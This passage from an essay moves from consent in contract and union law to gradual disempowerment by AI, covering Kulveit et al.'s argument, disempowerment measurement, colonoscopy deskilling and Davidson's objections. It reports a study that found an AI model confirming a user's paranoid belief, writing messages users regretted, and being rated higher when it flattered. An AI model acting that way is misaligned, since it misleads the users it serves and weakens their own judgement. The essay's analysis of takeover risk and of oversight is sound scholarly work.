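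This objection assumes that her signature shows what she wants for the whole group. In the original union example, a worker would most like to be the only one who signs ($100.90), then for nobody to sign ($100), then for everybody to sign ($1), and least of all to be the only one who refuses (10 cents). If the law lets her sign, she will. But if she could choose one rule for all the workers, including herself, she would ban signing. The ban therefore gives her the rule she would choose, and nobody has to claim to know her interests better than she does. Basu similarly set out to justify limits on contracts without appealing to any value beyond people's own welfare.

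By contrast, a motorist might hate seat belts so much that he would rather nobody wore one, himself included. A law that makes him wear one for his own safety is paternalistic, because he would also vote against the rule. So one test for paternalism is to ask people, preferably by secret ballot, whether they would support a restriction that applied to everyone, as with the hockey players and their helmets. Without such a test, officials could defend any restriction by claiming that people secretly want it.

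The ten workers who get nothing from the union would vote against the rule. Its purpose is to protect the other workers, so it isn't paternalistic towards these ten either. They can complain that it is unfair to make them pay for a benefit they don't share, but not that the law treats them as bad judges of their own interests.

A right that people can't give up may also work against them. The investors in *Abbott* wanted to give up their individual power to reject a settlement, because each would gain if the others gave it up too. The court didn't let them, which helped the company they were suing. A worker who gives up her right to join the union weakens her colleagues' position, but an investor who let the committee decide for him strengthened the group's position. The effect of such a limit therefore depends on what happens when many people give up the same right. The ethics rule also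 has a more paternalistic purpose, since it protects clients from agreements they may not fully understand.

### Four responses to failing consent

In a January 2026 *Columbia Law Review* article, Levinson and Pozen argue that American law has increasingly relied on consent over the past fifty years, while people have become less confident that consent can do what the law relies on it to do. They cite inequality, lack of information, reasoning errors, and political polarisation, and find that lawmakers and reformers are responding in the same four ways across many areas of law.

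The most common response is to lower the standard for what counts as consent. The law treats a click on a box as agreement to a contract, even if the customer does not know the terms or has no realistic alternative. Levinson and Pozen call this "defining consent down". It avoids disrupting business, since courts would otherwise have to reconsider a huge number of ordinary contracts. In the union example, this approach would treat 1,000 signatures as approval of the union's collapse.

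Reformers can also stop relying on consent and have the law require or forbid things directly, such as by banning some uses of personal data whatever customers agree to. Levinson and Pozen think this makes most sense where consent is mainly a means to something else, such as privacy, and keeps failing to provide it. It makes much less sense where consent is part of what gives a practice its value. A law about sex that ignored consent would be barbaric, and contract law without consent would no longer be contract law. Direct rules also leave people with less choice, and officials may write them badly.

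A third response is to improve consent by requiring clearer information, allowing people to withdraw, or forbidding certain kinds of pressure, as the European Union's data protection law does. Levinson and Pozen say that such reforms often achieve little, because they give people too much information or the wrong kind and leave the more powerful side as powerful as before. They wouldn't save the workers' union either, as we saw with the printed warning and the right to rejoin.

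Levinson and Pozen prefer to change the conditions in which people make agreements, a concern they share with Rawls. The government can reduce the power of dominant companies or make it easier for weaker parties to act together, for example through unions. Helping weaker parties act together addresses Neeman's problem directly, whereas breaking up a large employer might not. If the employer became two 500-worker firms, each signature would cost a worker 20 cents, and she would still sign for a dollar.

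But acting together can require overriding some of the people it is meant to help. Levinson and Pozen call this a "consent–consent tradeoff". Their main example is the agency fee, which workers had to pay to the union that bargained for them. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that public-sector unions could no longer collect such fees from employees who hadn't consented. Levinson and Pozen say the ruling put those employees' individual consent above their capacity to consent as a group.

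Wicksell would have had some sympathy with the ruling. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the day 2232* (2017) cites his view that it seems a "blatant injustice" to make someone pay for an activity that doesn't further his interests, which was the ten workers' position. Levinson and Pozen reply that it isn't obvious that paying a union to keep a job is more coercive than accepting an employer's terms because you need the money.

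Letting people refuse the fee also affects the other 990 workers. Suppose the union costs $20 per worker to run. Each of the 990 would gladly pay $20 for something worth $100 if they had to. But if the fee is voluntary, each can keep the $20 and rely on the others to pay, and the union may run out of money. It could try to refund only the ten workers who get nothing from it, which would cost just $200. But it can't tell who they are, and the other 990 would each have a reason to ask for a refund too.

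## Gradual disempowerment by AI as a test case

A union can bargain for its members because the employer needs their work. If machines did the work, all 1,000 workers could refuse the employer's dollar and stay in the union, and he would still have little reason to negotiate. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors raise a similar worry about whole societies. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over one role after another, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

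### The argument

It goes roughly like this:

1. Firms, governments and other institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and so on.
2. AI becomes better or cheaper than people in more and more of these roles.
3. Institutions that keep people in those roles lose out to institutions that replace them.
4. So institutions come to need people less, and people lose the leverage that kept institutions serving them.
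5. People also lose the skills, money and organisations they would need to reverse the change, so it may become permanent.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author, applies the first step to democracy. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he says that nations gave their citizens education and political power because doing so produced better armies and more productive economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says, and he expects AI to end that protection. Rich countries look after many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners, but this doesn't show what a state would do if it needed nobody's work. Pensioners vote, and the workers who pay for their pensions expect to grow old too.

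In the economy, people would lose their wages and then their say in what firms do. In culture, AI would produce more of the stories, news and companionship that shape what people value. Cultures that stopped their members from working or staying alive have tended to die out, but such cultures could survive once machines do the work. The state could tax AI companies instead of workers and use automated police and soldiers, so it would have less reason to fear its citizens. These losses can reinforce one another, since people with less money have less political influence, which makes it harder for them to protect their incomes.

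### A firm, its rivals and their regulator

Suppose fifty lenders employ loan officers to decide who gets a mortgage. One lender lets an AI system decide instead and uses the savings to offer cheaper loans. The other lenders lose customers until they do the same. The same kind of competition made the bakers open on Sundays, except that here the customers clearly gain by paying less.

Each lender that stops training loan officers also creates a small externality, because the regulator hired its inspectors from among those officers. The fifty lenders used to train twenty officers each a year. When the first lender stops, the supply falls from 1,000 a year to 980, which nobody notices, but once all fifty have stopped, nobody is learning to judge a mortgage application without AI.

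In a model from MIT, a loss like this can outweigh the benefits of AI. People who learn something for themselves also add to what their community knows, but they make less effort to learn if AI gives them good answers. Modestly accurate AI can make people better off overall in the model, while very accurate AI makes them worse off because the damage to shared knowledge exceeds the benefit to each user. The model is theoretical, so it shows how the loss could happen, not that it is happening.

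The regulator now has to check decisions that AI systems make much faster than its inspectors can read them. It starts using AI to check them, and later to write the detailed rules. Legislatures already hand many decisions to bodies such as central banks. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that this works because the legislature can monitor those bodies and take back their powers. If an AI system understood the legislature far better than the legislature understood the system, monitoring would be much harder.

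*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) draws on American administrative law for limits on delegating to AI. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its decisions, and must be extremely explicit when it delegates a major question. The article suggests delegating to AI only for specific purposes, perhaps ruling out some areas altogether, and involving the public in making rules. These limits seem sensible, but someone must be able to tell when an AI system has exceeded them.

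By this point the market is partly locked in, because neither the lenders nor the regulator has people who can do the old jobs. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if humanity loses both its influence and any realistic way to regain it, and says delegation alone doesn't establish this. The mortgage market wouldn't meet that standard, since the lenders could train new loan officers within a few years if they had to. For Kulveit's conclusion to follow, the same thing must happen in most important fields at once, including the courts and legislatures that people would use to reverse it.

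The lenders agreed to buy the AI systems and the borrowers agreed to their loans, but the loan officers agreed to neither. Their contracts probably let the lenders cut jobs, so a dismissed officer may have no claim against her own employer. But an officer dismissed by the first lender can look for work at forty-nine others, while one dismissed by the last has to leave the profession. Children, and citizens who neither borrow nor lend, took no part in any of these steps.

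Citizens have a stronger objection to what the regulator did than to what the lenders did. A lender that hands over its lending decisions gives up something of its own, whereas officials hold their authority on the public's behalf. By electing a legislature, voters may have authorised officials to use that authority, but hardly to give it away permanently.

### Evidence from an AI assistant

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that might give the user false beliefs, replace her moral judgement, or make decisions for her that ought to reflect her own values. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the other two authors, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

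Severe cases were rare. The most common was a severe risk of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In one example, the assistant confirmed a user's belief that conspirators were watching him. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

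The researchers found signs of actual harm as well as risk. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users sent a partner or relative a message the assistant had written, then regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret taking advice never go back to the assistant to say so.

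In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of each of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still held them. A user's approval of a conversation is therefore poor evidence that it didn't harm her. But the ratings cover whole conversations, and we don't know how the same users would have rated an assistant that challenged them more.

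High ratings could push companies towards such behaviour, since they often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. Choosing the answer it scored highest, from up to 32 for each prompt, did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers.

The study concerns whether individuals' beliefs and actions are accurate and their own, whereas Kulveit's claim about society concerns whether people can still steer their institutions together. Loan officers who never talk to an AI assistant can still lose their jobs to one. The researchers suggest a connection but didn't test it: people working with AI may outcompete people working without it, even if the work reflects their values less faithfully.

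### Evidence from colonoscopies

The fifth step of the argument depends partly on whether people can still do a job after AI has been helping them with it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors' reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on this. In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). They compared the doctors' colonoscopies without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

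The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. That is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the comparison was not randomised, so differences between the patients or the seasons might explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial didn't find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for patient characteristics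 and other factors.

The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss of skill, because its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. The trial also measured performance after the doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors worked without it at centres that routinely used it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about another colonoscopy study, calls that study's results reassuring. So it is still unclear whether using AI makes doctors worse at this task.

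Even if it does, this supports only a small part of the argument. A doctor who misses more growths without AI hasn't lost her say in how the hospital runs, and her patients may be better off if she nearly always has AI to help her. She might also recover her skill with practice. The Polish result suggests that a hospital may find it harder to go back to working without AI than its managers expected when they bought the system.

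### Counting who can decide

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux asks how people would know that they were starting to lose control of their future. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), the mathematician Alvin Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring this loss by looking at which groups can settle a decision. A group is a decisive coalition if its members get their way whenever they all agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive without any one of its members.

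Suppose a hospital board has five members and decides by majority vote. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The hospital replaces the members with AI systems one at a time.

| AI members | Coalitions of three humans | Two humans | One human | No humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
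| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each replacement changes one seat, but the third matters much more than the others because it gives the AI members a majority. Before it, the three remaining humans can still outvote them. After it, the AI members can decide everything without the humans, who need at least one AI member's vote to decide anything.

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. They describe three ways people can lose control: fewer humans may have a say, AI systems may gain a say of their own, or AI systems may control the agenda. For example, if an AI system chooses which three of a hundred proposals reach the hospital board, its five human members may have little control over what the hospital does.

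The process ends when one minimal coalition decides everything. In the model, it is irreversible from this point, which makes sense if that coalition also controls the rules for making decisions. But the coalition could be a single human dictator, so we have to know who belongs to it before we can say AI has disempowered humanity.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider participation thresholds, which would require a minimum human presence in the coalitions that make high-stakes decisions, such as those on war, government or critical infrastructure. They also recommend preserving the expertise people would need to take decisions back. On the hospital board, a threshold might require at least one human to vote in favor of a decision for it to pass. The human members could then block any decision by all withholding their votes, though none could block one alone.

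Such a threshold is a useful safeguard, but a weak one by itself. A human member who approves whatever the AI members recommend would satisfy it. So would a lender whose only remaining human is its owner, even though the people losing control, the dismissed loan officers and the public, have no say. Firms or countries that adopt strict thresholds may also fall behind rivals that don't.

### Whether handing over decisions is bad

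In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough forum notes, Tom Davidson objects that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned, meaning roughly that it does what the people it serves want. He says people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake.

Davidson also doubts that everyone would lose influence. If AI did all the work and earned no wages, all income would go to the people who own capital, and they could use AI to invest it. He therefore expects power to concentrate among a few people. He guesses that this outcome and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each about ten times more likely than all humans losing their influence to technically aligned AI.

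If he is right, the scenario is less likely to threaten humanity as a whole, but most people would still have much the same complaint. A dismissed loan officer has lost influence she never agreed to give up, whether it went to AI systems or to a few hundred shareholders.

Kulveit replied under the post that we have to ask whom the AI is aligned to. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, its officials may end up approving whatever the AI recommends. If it serves the president personally, the country is heading toward dictatorship. He added that formal power can become empty, as it has for Britain's king. Officials collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the money is spent. Owning shares may not protect people either, because their property is only as secure as the state makes it. A pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing, because she can't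 rely on a wage as a worker who loses her savings can.

Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after trying to rule against Parliament, and James II lost his throne. The example of the monarchy shows that someone can keep a title and lose its power, but it doesn't support the idea that this can happen without a struggle.

Davidson's objection is strong if a large majority understood what they were handing over to AI, voted for it and could take it back later. The public would have been asked, and people might reasonably want such an arrangement, just as they are glad to leave surgery to surgeons. The objection is weaker if the handover consists of thousands of separate purchases, because aligned AI may give people what they want without anyone having asked them who should be in charge.

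### Whether people would stop it in time

Davidson also thinks people could deal with these problems as they appear, because a slow process gives them time to understand what is happening and they would have AI to help them respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the related criticism that Kulveit's scenario includes only the feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out the resistance that history would lead us to expect. People also act on what they expect, as when customers who think a bank will fail rush to withdraw their money. So a society might turn against AI long before AI had replaced most workers.

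Jedlička is right that people wouldn't simply watch this happen. But many kinds of resistance work only while someone needs the people who resist. A strike can't stop a factory that runs without its workers. If the argument is right about where leverage comes from, resistance works better early, when the harm is still small and hard to see. The humans on the hospital board can easily vote to keep their majority while they have three seats, but not once they have two.

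Davidson tried to construct the most convincing version of the scenario. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. People who hand more over to AI get ahead of cautious people and come to believe that handing more over is good. They prefer assistants that flatter them, so companies stop selling ones that tell unwelcome truths. Hundreds of officials and executives would have to cooperate to stop the process, but they distrust one another and can't check whether a rival's AI will keep an agreement. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. The high ratings for conversations that encouraged false beliefs slightly support the part about flattery.

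In this version, nearly everyone may see the problem and still be unable to stop it alone. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* (2026), another forum post, argues that escaping such competition takes "better coordination, not better morals". That seems right, and it means waiting is safe only if people remain able to act together.

### An AI representative for everyone

Davidson suggests that many of the political problems could go away if each person had an AI that actively represented her interests. It could read proposed laws, warn her about bad ones and argue for her.

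In the union example, if a worker's AI representative considers only her income, it will advise her to take the employer's dollar, and 1,000 loyal representatives giving the same advice will end the union. Similarly, borrowers' representatives would all choose the cheapest lender, which would push the other lenders to replace their loan officers sooner.

Representatives would help much more if they could commit their workers to a joint agreement. They might negotiate a pledge among all 1,000 workers in seconds, which would remove much of the time and effort of reaching unanimity. But unless the pledge took effect only if every worker joined, each representative could still be tempted to hold out.

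Companies and governments would have AI representatives too. If a woman sues a large company today, the company can afford better lawyers, but her lawyer may still outwit them because they are all human. If both sides rely on AI, the company may be able to buy so much more computing power that she has almost no chance. Its AI systems can also share information and work towards one goal, while those of individual citizens would pursue different goals. We don't yet know how much advantage extra computing power gives in a negotiation, so this may be too pessimistic. It still seems better for people to have a weak representative than none, but they would probably also need a government that protects them from stronger ones.

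### Losing influence while getting richer

In most of the earlier cases, someone ended up with less money, more pain or a worse service, but gradual disempowerment could happen while everyone gets richer. Suppose AI doubles everybody's income over thirty years, but by the end ordinary people can no longer change what companies or governments do. Each step made people better off, so it seems nobody can complain of a loss.

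One answer is that influence protects people's future incomes. Suppose people can no longer do anything to stop whoever is in control from ceasing to provide for everyone else, and there is a 2% chance of this each year. The chance that it happens within 35 years is about 51%. The woman with the payment app was in a similar position until the company raised its fee. If each step makes people's incomes a little less secure, some steps that looked like gains may have been losses.

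But if the incomes are perfectly secure, the complaint is much more like that of the villager who was doing well on the mainland but objected that nobody had decided to end the village. And losing influence isn't always an injustice. European aristocrats lost much of their power as industry grew, even though many stayed rich, and hardly anyone thinks other people needed their permission. However, their power went partly to people who had been unfairly denied a say, and the aristocrats kept a say of their own, whereas ordinary people in the AI scenario would have none.

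A consent-based objection to this outcome would have to show that people have a claim to some control over their society, even if they would be just as well off without it. If people have this claim, making them richer doesn't give anyone permission to take that control away, just as saving a patient's life doesn't give a doctor permission to force a transfusion on him. No one could waive the claim on everybody's behalf by buying a cheaper mortgage. A fair vote might waive it for the people who live under its result, but a permanent handover would also bind their children, who couldn't vote to reverse it when they grew up, as they could with an ordinary law.
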